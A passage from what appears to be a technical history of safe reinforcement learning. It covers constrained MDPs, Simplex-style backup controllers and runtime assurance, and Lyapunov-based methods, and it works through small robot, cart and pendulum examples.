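The robot makes only one decision per trip, so flow balance only requires x(short) + x(long) = 1. The objective is 9.5 x(short) + 8 x(long), and the cost limit is 0.05 x(short) ≤ 0.02. The best policy is to take the short route as often as the limit allows, with probability 0.4. Its expected reward is then 0.4 × 9.5 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.6, and the robot still falls on average once in fifty trips.

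Discounting matters once there is more than one trip. Suppose the robot makes a trip every day forever, with γ = 0.9, and somebody picks it up after each fall. The discounted number of trips, X, satisfies X = 1 + 0.9X, so X = 10. A limit of 0.2 discounted falls allows 4 discounted trips on the short route, so the robot again takes that route with probability 0.4.

Some authors multiply the occupation measure by 1 − γ so that it sums to 1. They must then multiply the cost limit by the same factor, but Kushwaha and colleagues omit this step from the program they print. With the limit left at 0.2, their program would let the daily robot take the short route on every trip, because the scaled number of falls would be 0.05. The true discounted number would be 0.5, which is above the limit.

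### Coin tosses and starting points

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one definite action in each state. Here, always taking the long route earns 8 and always taking the short one breaks the limit, so the robot can reach an average of 8.6 only by choosing between them at random with the right probabilities.

Linear programming also shows how much randomness a CMDP needs. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints, not counting the non-negativity constraints. With n states and one cost limit, such a solution has at most n + 1 non-zero variables. Each state the policy visits needs at least one of them, so the policy chooses between two actions in at most one state. Each additional cost limit allows one more action.

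That still means tossing the coin on every visit, which for the daily robot is every day. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, found optimal policies in which the number of constraints limits how much randomisation occurs over a whole run. The robot could take the short route for four days, take it on the fifth with probability 0.86, and take the long route from then on. This uses the same 4 discounted trips and earns the same total, 86, with one coin toss.

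The best policy can also depend on where the system starts. If every trip begins at the first depot, the robot should take the short route with probability 0.4. If half of all trips begin at a second depot that has only the long route, those trips involve no falls, so the robot can take the short route from the first depot with probability 0.8 and still average 0.02 falls per trip. This can't happen in an ordinary MDP, because one policy is best from every starting state.

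An engineer who is unsure of the starting distribution could solve a separate problem for each starting state, but Tercan and Ozay consider this intractable for large systems. They instead use the solution for one starting distribution to bound the optimal value for another. In their numerical comparison, the tightest bound comes from the Lagrange multipliers of the cost constraints.

### The price of a fall

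A Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost. This gives an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, which dynamic programming can solve. Each trip on the short route then has an expected reward of 9.5 − 0.05λ, compared with 8 for the long route.

For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the best penalised value plus λd is an upper bound on the return the robot can achieve while keeping its expected cost within the limit d. This is because the expected penalty for any policy within the limit is at most λd.

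| Price λ | Short route after the penalty | Best choice | Upper bound on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | Short | 9.5 |
| 20 | 8.5 | Short | 8.9 |
| 30 | 8.0 | Either | 8.6 |
| 40 | 7.5 | Long | 8.8 |

The lowest bound, at λ = 30, equals the robot's reward of 8.6. Altman proved in 1998 that, under suitable conditions, there is no gap between the two even with infinitely many states. The multiplier also measures how much reward the owner gives up because of the limit. Raising the limit from 0.02 to 0.03 expected falls would add 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 to the reward.

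Even the right penalty for falling doesn't determine the policy, though. At exactly 30 the two routes tie, and the robot has no reason to prefer a probability of 0.4 to any other. Below 30 it always takes the short route, and above 30 it never does. A designer who replaces the limit with a fixed penalty will therefore get one extreme or the other, unless something else sets the probability.

The penalty does make the fourth route from the discussion of risk-sensitive criteria unattractive. That route earned 9 and always ended in a fall, so at λ = 30 it is worth 9 − 30 = −21.

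### What an average leaves open

A limit on expected cost does not bound the cost of a single run. A robot that falls once in one run out of 50 and a robot that falls ten times in one run out of 500 are equally safe by the CMDP's measure, because both have an expected cost of 0.02 falls per run.

Gu and colleagues list a stricter, probabilistic limit, usually called a chance constraint. If the bound on a run is, say, five falls, this constraint distinguishes the two robots. On a single trip, where the cost is either 0 or 1, it is equivalent to a limit on expected cost, because requiring at least a 98% chance of no fall is the same as allowing at most 0.02 expected falls.

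The strictest version requires the bound to hold with probability one. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a discounted problem with such a limit can be converted to a standard MDP and solved by ordinary dynamic programming. To stay within a budget on every run, the controller has to track how much of it is left. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this with a small example in which two histories lead to the same state, one with the full budget left and the other with only part of it. A risky action is acceptable only after the first history, so no rule based only on the state can choose correctly in both cases.

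Adding the remaining budget to the state solves this, and also works for chance constraints. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) proves by backward induction that the probability of ever overspending depends on the past only through the current state, the remaining budgets and the time. The larger state requires more computation, as it does for CVaR.

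Strict limits have another drawback. If the robot may never fall, it must always take the long route and give up 0.6 of reward per trip. If even the long route carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fall, no policy satisfies the limit.

A policy can also meet a limit on the average while being dangerous later. Suppose the daily robot takes the long route for nine days and the short route every day after that. Discounting shrinks the later falls, so the expected total is 0.19, within the limit of 0.2. But if the count restarts on the tenth day, the expected discounted total is 0.5, which is above the limit.

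Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, rule this out by applying a limit after every history that can occur. From that point on, the expected discounted cost must not exceed a threshold set for the current state. This changes the problem considerably, because a policy that uses the history can now earn more than one based only on the current state. In their example, a process starts in one of two states with equal probability and moves to a third, where it can earn a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. One starting state has a threshold of 0 and the other a threshold of 1. A policy based only on the current state can never take the reward, whereas one that also uses the starting state can take it when the process began in the state with a threshold of 1, which happens half the time.

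They prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard. Policies with memory are easier to find. Their algorithm carries forward two targets, the reward and the cost still to come, instead of storing the history, and it runs in polynomial time if the user accepts small errors in both.

### Haviv's objection

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, objected on different grounds. Bellman's principle of optimality holds that if a policy is optimal from the start, the rest of it is optimal from any state it reaches. Haviv found a constrained problem in which the only optimal policy violates this principle.

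Chong, Miller and Adaska reproduce the example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). The process starts in state x and moves with probability 0.5 to chain 1, a part of the system it can never leave. There it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it moves to state y, where the controller makes the only decision. Action a leads to chain 2, which pays $10 per step. Action b leads to chain 3, which pays $20 per step, but there the process spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

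Starting from x, action b gives 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%, which is too much, so the controller has to choose a. Starting from y, action b gives 10% and is clearly better. A controller that has reached y must therefore reject the better action because of what would have happened in chain 1, which it can no longer enter.

Chong and colleagues first reply that the policy is still optimal at y, but for a different limit. Chain 1 accounts for 10 of the 12.5 percentage points. Dividing the remaining 2.5 points by the 0.5 probability of reaching y gives a limit of 5% at y, which rules out action b. Bellman's equation also still holds once the weighted cost is subtracted from the reward.

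They suspect that this would not satisfy Haviv, and they give their own example in which the problem is worse. Someone must keep the expected share of time spent broke below 30%, and has a small chance of winning a lottery. Because a win is so unlikely, what the winner does hardly affects the average. If the chance is below one in eleven, the optimal plan is to squander the prize. Averaging made the limit at y too tight in Haviv's example, but here it means the limit no longer constrains the winner.

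Haviv's remedy was to impose the limit on each sample path, so that it holds with probability one. This stops the lottery winner from squandering, but Haviv acknowledged that it doesn't solve the original example, because half of all runs end up in chain 1 at 20% and no policy can prevent that.

Chong and colleagues prefer to limit only what the controller can influence. With separate limits on chains 2 and 3 and none on chain 1, action b is right from either starting point. This works in the example, but the designer must separate avoidable from unavoidable harm beforehand, which is harder when an earlier action changes the odds of entering chain 1.

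*On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) considers a system that must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states with a given probability. It recasts the problem as a zero-sum game and uses a form of value iteration to compute the Lagrangian, which is the objective plus the weighted constraints. A modified Q-learning algorithm then learns the Lagrangian from data, with error bounds.

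Whether Haviv found a defect depends on what the limit is for. If it is a budget that many runs share, such as the number of packets a network may lose in a month, then losses in one branch leave less for the others, and choosing a at y is sensible. If it is meant to protect a person standing next to the robot at y, events in a branch that did not occur are irrelevant. The CMDP came from problems with shared budgets, but safety problems are often of the second kind.

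### Learning under a limit

The linear program needs the transition probabilities, which a learner does not have. In 1998, Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári made an early attempt to do without them. Their multi-criteria reinforcement learning compares vectors of values by a fixed ordering. One such ordering ranks first by whether safety reaches a threshold and then by reward. A learner that applied this rule to single actions would send the robot the long way every time and earn 8, because ranking actions does not produce the 0.4 mixture.

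Other methods learn the price. After each trip, the learner raises λ if the cost was above the limit and lowers it otherwise:

λ ← max{0, λ + α(cost − d)}

Suppose the robot always takes the route that is best at the current value of the Lagrange multiplier. Below 30 it takes the short route, and the multiplier rises by an average of 0.03α per trip. Above 30 it takes the long route, and the multiplier falls by 0.02α. The rises and falls balance when the robot takes the short route on 40% of its trips. Over time the learner finds the right mixture of routes, although on any given day it follows one of the two extreme policies.

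Vivek Borkar, who had earlier adapted Q-learning to exponential utility, published an actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs in 2005. In an actor-critic method, the critic estimates values while the actor gradually adjusts the policy. Borkar's algorithm also adjusts the Lagrange multiplier, but more slowly than the other two, so that the values and the policy can settle while the multiplier is nearly constant. Constrained policy optimisation for deep networks and Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov methods later used the same CMDP formulation.

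García and Fernández describe a variant from Geibel (2006) that constrains the return itself, requiring its expected value to stay above a threshold. This suits someone who already has a reasonably good policy and wants to improve it by exploring without losing too much. But like the risk-sensitive criteria, a threshold on return accounts for harm only if the reward function includes it.

Abe and co-workers (2010) used constrained reinforcement learning in a system for optimising tax collection at the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance, subject to legal, business and resource constraints. Unlike limits that depend on whole trajectories, these constraints were fixed and known at each round of learning. The application is closer to Altman's work on networks than to preventing a robot from falling.

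García and Fernández's criticisms of the constrained approach include that the threshold is hard to choose and that the approach does not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. The robot that adjusts its penalty λ shows why the second criticism is serious. Starting from λ = 0 with α = 1, it needs about 1,000 trips to raise λ to 30 and falls about 50 times in those trips, although the limit would allow only 20. With α = 10 it needs only about 100 trips and five falls, but each fall moves λ by nearly 10, so λ never settles.

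## Backup controllers, the Simplex architecture and runtime assurance

A robot that learns a penalty for falling has to fall several times before the penalty is large enough to stop it. In the early 1990s, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute were working on systems where a single failure could be too expensive, such as factories and airborne radar. Their solution, the Simplex architecture, runs a simple, trusted controller alongside an untrusted one and switches to the trusted controller before the untrusted one can do harm. The untrusted controller they had in mind was new software, not a machine that learns.

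### Upgrading a plant that cannot stop

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) introduces the problem with two stories from industry. In the first, a research department improved a product's yield and quality on a pilot plant. The change needed only small edits to the control code, but the line manager persuaded the company not to install it because the technician who wrote the code had left and the last attempt to modify it had brought the whole process down. In the second, a factory replaced a failed machine with a better one from a new vendor, and connecting it to the existing equipment cost several times as much as the machine.

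The usual protection was to run copies of the software on several computers and use the majority's output. But the copies have the same bugs, and voting also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the "upgrade paradox". If a minority of the computers get the new software, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If a majority get it and it has a bug, the system fails.

Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, used a small model to argue that having several teams write different programs for the same job may not help either. Foo sets out the model in a seminar presentation, also called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. With suitable units, a program of complexity C written with effort E works with probability exp(−C/E). If C = 1 and E = 10, one program works with probability 0.905. If three teams split the same effort equally, each program works with probability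 0.741, and at least two of the three work with probability 0.833. A majority vote is then less reliable than the single program, even on the generous assumption that the teams' mistakes are independent. With C = 1, the vote becomes more reliable only when E is above about 22.

Sha concluded that reliability depends less on diversity than on having a simple core that protects the critical functions. Foo illustrates this with sorting. Suppose a programmer can verify bubble sort, which is slow, but not quicksort, which is fast. The program can run quicksort and pass the result to bubble sort. If quicksort worked, bubble sort needs only one pass to confirm it, and if the order is wrong, bubble sort corrects it. (This assumes that quicksort hasn't lost any items.)

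Simplex pairs an advanced controller with a simple, cautious and verified backup controller. The advanced controller can be as complicated as its designers like, and nobody has to verify it. A decision module reads the state of the plant and determines which controller to use.

The software also has to stop a faulty advanced controller from getting around this arrangement. In the 1995 design, the advanced controller can communicate with the rest of the system only through the backup's module. The backup can also have a higher priority on the processor, so that an endless loop in the advanced controller can't use up the time the backup needs. New software first runs without controlling anything while the system monitors its output. The new software takes over once that output has settled.

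Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it was running and to add any bugs they liked. They reported, without giving measurements, that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it. Danbing Seto, Bruce Krogh and colleagues then brought the idea to control engineers in two 1998 papers, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* and *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*. The second paper applied it to a plasma process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

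### Where the backup has to take over

The decision module must switch to the backup before the plant reaches the edge of its permitted range, because momentum may otherwise carry the plant past the edge whatever the backup does. The module therefore needs a recoverable region, a set of permitted states from which the backup is certain to keep the plant within that range. Sha also required the backup to return the plant to its operating point.

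A Lyapunov function for the plant under the backup controller provides such a region. Suppose an untested program drives a motor on the pendulum described at the start of this history, and the pendulum would hit a glass if it swung to 30 degrees. The backup switches the motor off, after which the pendulum's energy V never rises. A pendulum at rest at 30 degrees has energy mgl(1 − cos 30°), or about 0.134mgl. If the backup takes over while V is below that level, the pendulum can't reach the glass.

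This rule depends on speed as well as position. For a frictionless pendulum one metre long, the speed limit at the bottom of the swing is 1.62 m/s. A pendulum passing that point at 2 m/s is still 30 degrees from the glass, but it is moving fast enough to swing to 37 degrees.

For a linear system, a computer can search for the region. Let ẋ = Ax describe the plant under the backup, with x measured from the operating point, and try V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix and V is positive everywhere except at x = 0. V always decreases away from that point if xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x is negative for every other x. The states where V ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid. If the operating limits are aᵢᵀx ≤ 1, the ellipsoid lies within them when

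aᵢᵀP⁻¹aᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

Among the matrices P that meet these conditions, the engineer chooses the one whose ellipsoid has the largest volume. Standard software for linear matrix inequalities can solve this problem, which made the method practical in the 1990s.

The limits form a shape with flat sides, so an ellipsoid leaves out its corners, where some states may be recoverable. Later methods calculate which states the plant can reach. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) does this while the system is running.

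### A cart approaching a wall

A cart is moving towards a wall at 2 m/s. It can accelerate or brake at up to 4 m/s², and the decision module checks it every 0.1 s. The backup controller brakes as hard as it can, so a cart moving at speed v stops in v²/(2 × 4) metres, which is 0.5 m at 2 m/s.

Taking over at 0.5 m would be too late, because the advanced controller stays in charge until the next check. In the worst case, the cart accelerates until then, covering 2 × 0.1 + ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.22 m and reaching 2.4 m/s. It then needs another 2.4²/8 = 0.72 m to stop, so the backup must take over when the wall is nearer than 0.94 m. If the module let the cart continue when it was 0.6 m from the wall, the cart could hit the wall at about 1.65 m/s.

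If the module can see the action that the advanced controller proposes, it doesn't have to assume the worst:

| Proposed action for the next 0.1 s | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Braking distance | Backup takes over within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.22 m | 2.4 m/s | 0.72 m | 0.94 m |
| Hold speed | 0.20 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.70 m |
| Brake | 0.18 m | 1.6 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.50 m |

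Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, list two kinds of test. A designer can shrink the recoverable region by the most the state could change in one step, or simulate the result of the proposed action. If the dynamics are uncertain, the module has to compute every state the plant might reach. Checking more often also helps, and a check every 0.01 s cuts the cart's worst-case takeover distance from 0.94 m to 0.54 m.

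A backup can help the robot with two routes only if there is some warning before a fall, because otherwise it cannot act in time. Without that warning, a decision module that tolerates no falls must send the robot the long way, for a reward of 8. Suppose the robot always stumbles before it falls, and the backup can then make it sit down, which ends the trip with a reward of 0 but no fall. The short route still earns 9.5 on average, now with no falls. If the backup catches only four stumbles in five, the short route leads to 0.01 falls per trip, which is within the limit of 0.02. Without a backup, that limit allowed the robot to take the short route on only 40% of its trips.

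### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aircraft designers had already paired complex controllers with simpler ones. Sha's example, as Foo presents it, is the flight control system of the Boeing 777, which has three parallel channels, each with three different processors. Its software contains a new, sophisticated primary controller and a secondary one based on the older Boeing 747. The extra processors protect against hardware failures, but a design error in the primary controller would affect all of them, so the older controller is there as a backup.

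Aerospace engineers came to use the term runtime assurance for the general method of monitoring a running system and, when needed, switching to a verified action or correcting towards one. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, an Air Force-funded presentation, traces the approach to the work of Sha, Krogh and Seto. The project behind the presentation extended that work to several backups with different recovery actions.

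The primary controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover, as the aircraft passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force had begun fitting the system less than two years earlier.

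Hobbs and colleagues define a runtime assurance mechanism as one that keeps the state within its limits and, subject to that, changes the primary controller's commands as little as possible. Some mechanisms switch to a backup, as Simplex does, and others adjust each command slightly, as barrier-function filters do. Both kinds must keep the system in an invariant set inside those limits.

Much of the interest in runtime assurance comes from certification. Commercial aviation rules require designers to show that safety holds for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly that long, so testing alone can't provide the evidence, and a large neural network is hard to analyse directly. With runtime assurance, engineers base the proof only on the monitor and the backup controller. The proof gets no harder as the primary controller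 grows more complex, and they don't have to repeat it when that controller changes.

The standards organisation ASTM adopted a version of this approach in F3269-17, which covers ways to keep a drone's flight within safe bounds when its software includes "complex functions". Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) treats a learned component as one of these functions. According to the company's slides, such a component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture is meant to keep that from affecting safety. Brat and Pai's *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (2023) gives preliminary recommendations for NASA.

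### Learned controllers with a backup

Simplex needed little change to accommodate reinforcement learning, because its guarantee never depended on how the advanced controller worked. *SOTER* (Desai and Ghosh, 2018) turned Simplex into a programming framework for robots. The programmer declares an uncertified controller, a certified one and a safety specification, and the framework combines them into a module. Desai and Ghosh proved that every well-formed module satisfies its specification, and a robot's software can contain many such modules. Their case study was a drone surveillance system. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) moved the framework to the Robot Operating System and tested it on a team of surveillance robots, which stayed safe in simulation even with unknown and untrusted components.

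In Neural Simplex, the advanced controller is a neural network that is retrained after the backup takes over. Phan and colleagues point out that in traditional Simplex the backup then stays in control permanently. In their version, the network continues to propose actions while the backup controls the system, and a simulator computes the state each proposed action would have led to. Actions that would have left the recoverable region get a large negative reward, and the others get a reward for performance. The network trains on these samples, and the decision module later returns control to it.

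Phan and colleagues offer two rules for returning control to the network. The module can simulate the network for a number of steps and hand over control only if the backup would not have to step in again during that time. Or it can wait until the plant is far enough from any state in which the network would trigger a takeover. (The printed formula for this rule uses the greatest distance to such a state, but it should use the smallest.) They report that the exact settings made little difference. They applied the method to an inverted pendulum, a rover crossing an obstacle field and an artificial pancreas.

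The Black-Box Simplex Architecture, proposed in 2021, does not require even the backup to be verified in advance. While the system runs, the decision module accepts an action only after checking a complete plan that begins with it. For the cart, the plan might be to accelerate for 0.1 s and then brake for 0.6 s. If the cart would stop before the wall, the module accepts the action and keeps the braking part in reserve. Otherwise, it carries out the reserve plan from the previous check. The backup can therefore be another neural network. In simulated groups of F-16s, such networks prevented collisions despite occasionally proposing unsafe actions. The method requires more computation at every check.

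By 2026, pairing an AI controller with a backup had become an ordinary starting point for design. Adhikary and Dey (2026) assume this setup in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* and focus on the backup. They object that existing design methods set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous trajectory and do not try to maximize the safe operating region.

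### What the guarantee rests on

All these systems can use an untrusted advanced controller only because they rely on the backup, the monitor and the model of the plant. If the cart's brakes slow it at only 3 m/s² on a wet floor, taking over at 0.94 m is too late. In the worst case, the cart reaches 2.4 m/s with 0.72 m left and hits the wall at 1.2 m/s, even though the decision module and the backup both worked as designed.

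Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from its model. One remedy is to include the possible differences in the model, which makes the backup take over earlier. An engineer who assumed brakes of 3 m/s² from the start would set the distance at 1.18 m. A failure during operation is harder to allow for. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha found in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change the dynamics enough to invalidate the original design, and they developed a version of Simplex for simultaneous software and physical failures. The limits can also change, as when someone leaves a pallet in front of the wall and a region calculated for the wall alone no longer protects the cart.

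Some industries lack a precise model of the system being controlled. Foo notes that engineers in chemical process control may have to find the recoverable region by experiment. The region is then supported only by tests, not by a proof.

The monitor must track the state of the plant and act in time. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, Crenshaw (2008) applied Simplex to the camera system that located a fleet of model cars, which sometimes collided because the system misjudged their positions. In her trials, the system then reported the cars' positions correctly at least 99% of the time. It also reported a confidence level, so that other components could stop a car whose position was uncertain. But a 1% error rate is far too high for a monitor that must meet an aviation standard.

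Delay can be just as serious. Sha and colleagues proved that in a group of three computers, two can remove a faulty leader within two sampling periods of a detectable violation. With a sampling period of 0.1 s, the cart could accelerate for 0.2 s and cover 0.48 m. It would then need another 0.98 m to stop, so the takeover distance would have to be 1.46 m.

### The cost of stepping in

A backup that often takes over can make the system perform badly. If the cart is supposed to dock at the wall, the backup prevents this by stopping it 0.44 m away, and in traditional Simplex the cart stays there. Returning control too soon causes a different problem. After 0.1 s of braking, the cart is moving at 1.6 m/s and is 0.76 m from the wall. The worst-case takeover distance at that speed is 0.68 m, so a rule that simply compares the two distances would immediately return control to a controller that might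 accelerate again.

According to Foo's summary, Sha answered the objection about performance by arguing that the backup can usually stabilise the plant from a wider range of states than the advanced controller can, so it shouldn't interfere with it. This is reasonable when engineers design the backup for stability and the advanced controller for precision around an operating point, but less convincing for a learned controller, which may earn its reward by working close to the limits. Faster checks, larger recoverable regions and the delayed return of control in Neural Simplex matter more for such a controller.

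The main objection to backups in reinforcement learning is that they can hide the learner's mistakes from it. Phan and colleagues tested this on the inverted pendulum with two common learning algorithms, DDPG and TRPO. In one set of runs, the backup replaced each unsafe action and the algorithm trained on the replacement. In the other, the algorithm trained on its own unsafe action with a penalty attached, and the backup then brought the run to a safe end. Each learner trained for a million time steps and was then tested without the backup on the same 1,000 random starting states.

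The learners trained on the backup's actions proposed an unsafe action in every one of the 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did. This is probably because, when the backup replaces an action and the learner sees only the replacement and its reward, nothing lowers the learner's estimate of the value of the action it originally proposed.

The result comes from one small task, and the training methods also differed in whether a run continued after an unsafe proposal, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. It still shows that replacing unsafe actions during training is not enough to teach a learner to avoid them. Hobbs and colleagues likewise regard runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in a system, not as a substitute for some confidence in its primary controller.

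## Lyapunov functions, from Perkins and Barto to neural certificates

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) removed dangerous actions beforehand instead of using a backup controller to override them. They designed the learner's actions so that each one lowers a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity introduced with the pendulum. The system then makes progress towards its goal even if the learner chooses actions at random. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner chooses, so it covers any learning algorithm at any stage of training.

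Perkins and Barto built on an older idea, which they trace to a 1960 survey by Kalman and Bertram. A system can usually descend a Lyapunov function in several ways, and an engineer can choose among them to improve some other measure of performance. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) credits Perkins and Barto with the first use of Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning. But Perkins and Barto themselves describe a similar 1994 paper by Singh, Barto and two colleagues, in which a robot learned to mix the downhill directions of two Lyapunov functions and never collided with anything.

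### Every action goes downhill

Let T be the set of goal states and L a function that is positive everywhere outside T. Theorem 1 requires that every allowed action, from every state outside T, either brings the system into T or lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ. From a state s, the system then enters T within

⌈L(s)/Δ⌉ steps

where the brackets mean rounding up. If it had not entered T by then, L would have fallen to zero or below, which is impossible outside T.

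Perkins and Barto tried this on a pendulum without friction, choosing units in which its mass, its length and gravity all equal 1. They measured the angle θ from the upright position, so the motion obeys

θ̈ = sin θ + u

where u is the torque from a motor. The motor can supply at most 0.225, less than a quarter of what it would take to hold the pendulum horizontal. The controller therefore has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. The energy is

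E = 1 + cos θ + ½θ̇²

which is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright at rest. A pendulum with an energy of exactly 2 and no torque will swing up and approach the upright position by itself. The task is therefore to raise E to 2, and L = 2 − E measures how much energy is missing.

The energy changes at the rate θ̇u, so torque in the direction of motion adds energy. But always applying the same amount of torque in that direction can fail, because at some angles the torque balances gravity, and a pendulum near such an angle may move so slowly that it gains almost no energy. Perkins and Barto used control laws that halve the torque near these angles. They proved that applying either of two such laws, one stronger than the other, for one second adds at least some fixed amount of energy from any starting state, unless the pendulum reaches the goal first. If that amount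 were 0.03, a pendulum hanging at rest would reach the required energy within 67 one-second actions.

The controller turns off the torque once the energy reaches 2, so the energy never goes higher. Perkins and Barto count this as a safety constraint, since too much energy could damage equipment or cause dangerously fast motion. In their simulation, however, the energy usually overshot 2 by about 0.0001, and a small braking torque removed the excess.

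### What the constraint cost

The experiments compared four sets of actions, with 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials for each. The learner used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the learner takes next instead of the best one. It chose a random action one time in ten. A test trial without random actions followed every learning trial, and any trial that lasted 900 seconds counted as a failure.

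| Available actions | Success in first 10 test trials | Mean time, last 1,000 test trials | Mean time, last 1,000 learning trials | Longest test trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two energy-raising laws | 100% | 21.0 s | 21.2 s | 35.2 s |
| The same two laws and two constant torques | 96.0% | 19.8 s | 21.0 s | Timed out |
| Two constant torques | 82.4% | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | Timed out |
| Two constant torques and a balancing law, without the energy rule | 50.4% | 18.7 s | 22.3 s | Timed out |

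The constrained learner performed well from the start, averaging 25.4 seconds in its first ten test trials, compared with 584 seconds for the least constrained one. By the end of training, however, the least constrained learner was 2.3 seconds faster.

The reason is that a pendulum gains little energy when it is moving slowly, as it does when changing direction. Pushing briefly against its motion turns it around sooner, which loses energy at first but gains more over the whole swing. The constraint rules this out. The constrained learner could make up only part of the difference, by using the weaker torque at the right moments. It was still faster than the stronger law used alone, which took 24.8 seconds.

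That comparison uses test trials, in which the learners no longer explored. In the last 1,000 learning trials, where one action in ten was still random, the constrained learner was faster by 1.1 seconds. The constraint therefore makes the learner slower once training stops, but in this task it would have helped a system that kept exploring.

Random actions also helped the unconstrained learners early on. The least constrained one succeeded in 88.4% of its first ten learning trials, compared with 50.4% in tests. A poor policy can repeat a useless cycle indefinitely, and an occasional random action breaks it. Exploration helped here because the learned policy was worse than chance, though exploration is often the dangerous part of reinforcement learning.

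### Noise and a robot arm

Theorem 1 doesn't apply when noise can undo the effect of any action. Perkins and Barto's second theorem requires only that L has an upper limit and that each step has at least some fixed chance of lowering L by Δ or reaching the goal. The system then eventually reaches the goal with probability one.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2000), Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto had already used an argument of this kind to give a learner more freedom. In two of their designs, a controller that always lowers L takes over on randomly chosen steps. On the remaining steps, one design forbids the learner to raise L, while the other lets it take any action.

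Both designs eventually reach the goal, but their guarantees on how long this takes differ enormously. Suppose L starts at its upper limit of 2, Δ is 0.1, and the proven controller acts on half of all steps. If the learner can't raise L, the proven controller needs at most 20 turns, which takes at most 40 steps on average. If the learner can undo all progress, the proof relies on the proven controller acting 20 times in a row. The chance of that in any block of 20 steps is about one in a million, so the proof only guarantees an average of at most about 21 million steps.

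A guarantee of eventual success can even add nothing, because any controller would eventually succeed. Perkins and Barto added noise to the pendulum's position and trained the learner to keep it within about 30 degrees of upright. With this noise, the pendulum eventually reaches that range with probability one under any controller. The Lyapunov-based actions still made a large difference at first. In the first ten tests, each 999 seconds long, the pendulum spent an average of 287 seconds outside the range with these actions and 925 seconds with constant torques. After training, the averages were 193 and 203 seconds, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

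The last experiments used a simulated robot arm with three joints and a state of three angles and three speeds. Each trial penalized the arm's distance from its target position and the torque it used. A standard controller could always bring the arm to its target, and the analysis of that controller supplied a Lyapunov function. For the constrained learner, Perkins and Barto added a test to four other control laws. The arm follows the chosen law while that law lowers the Lyapunov function fast enough, and otherwise follows the standard controller. This resembles the switching rule in Simplex, but uses a required rate of descent instead of a boundary.

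Without noise, the highest cost of any single test trial was 2,412 for the constrained learner and 244,510 for the unconstrained one. The unconstrained learner's choices included the standard controller and two variants, each of which would have reached the target if used alone. But switching between these and other controllers can keep the arm moving forever, so providing safe actions is not enough if the learner can combine them with unsafe ones.

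The constraint again limited the final policy's performance. In the last tests, the constrained learner's average cost was 320, compared with 284 for the unconstrained learner. Both improved on the standard controller's 434. While exploration continued, the constrained learner had a lower cost than the unconstrained learner, 353 compared with 442.

Perkins and Barto acknowledged that their pendulum and arm examples assumed known dynamics, and that in such cases learning on the real system "is not strictly necessary". An engineer could train the learner in simulation, where failures do no harm. The approach would be most useful for a system whose dynamics are partly unknown, but then the engineer can't be sure that an action lowers L. Perkins and Barto suggested looking for a single Lyapunov function that works for a whole class of possible systems, and left that for future work.

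### Learning the dynamics

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, addressed this by learning the dynamics from data and tracking the learned model's uncertainty. Their method starts with a rough model and estimates its errors with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty at every point, with less uncertainty near the data.

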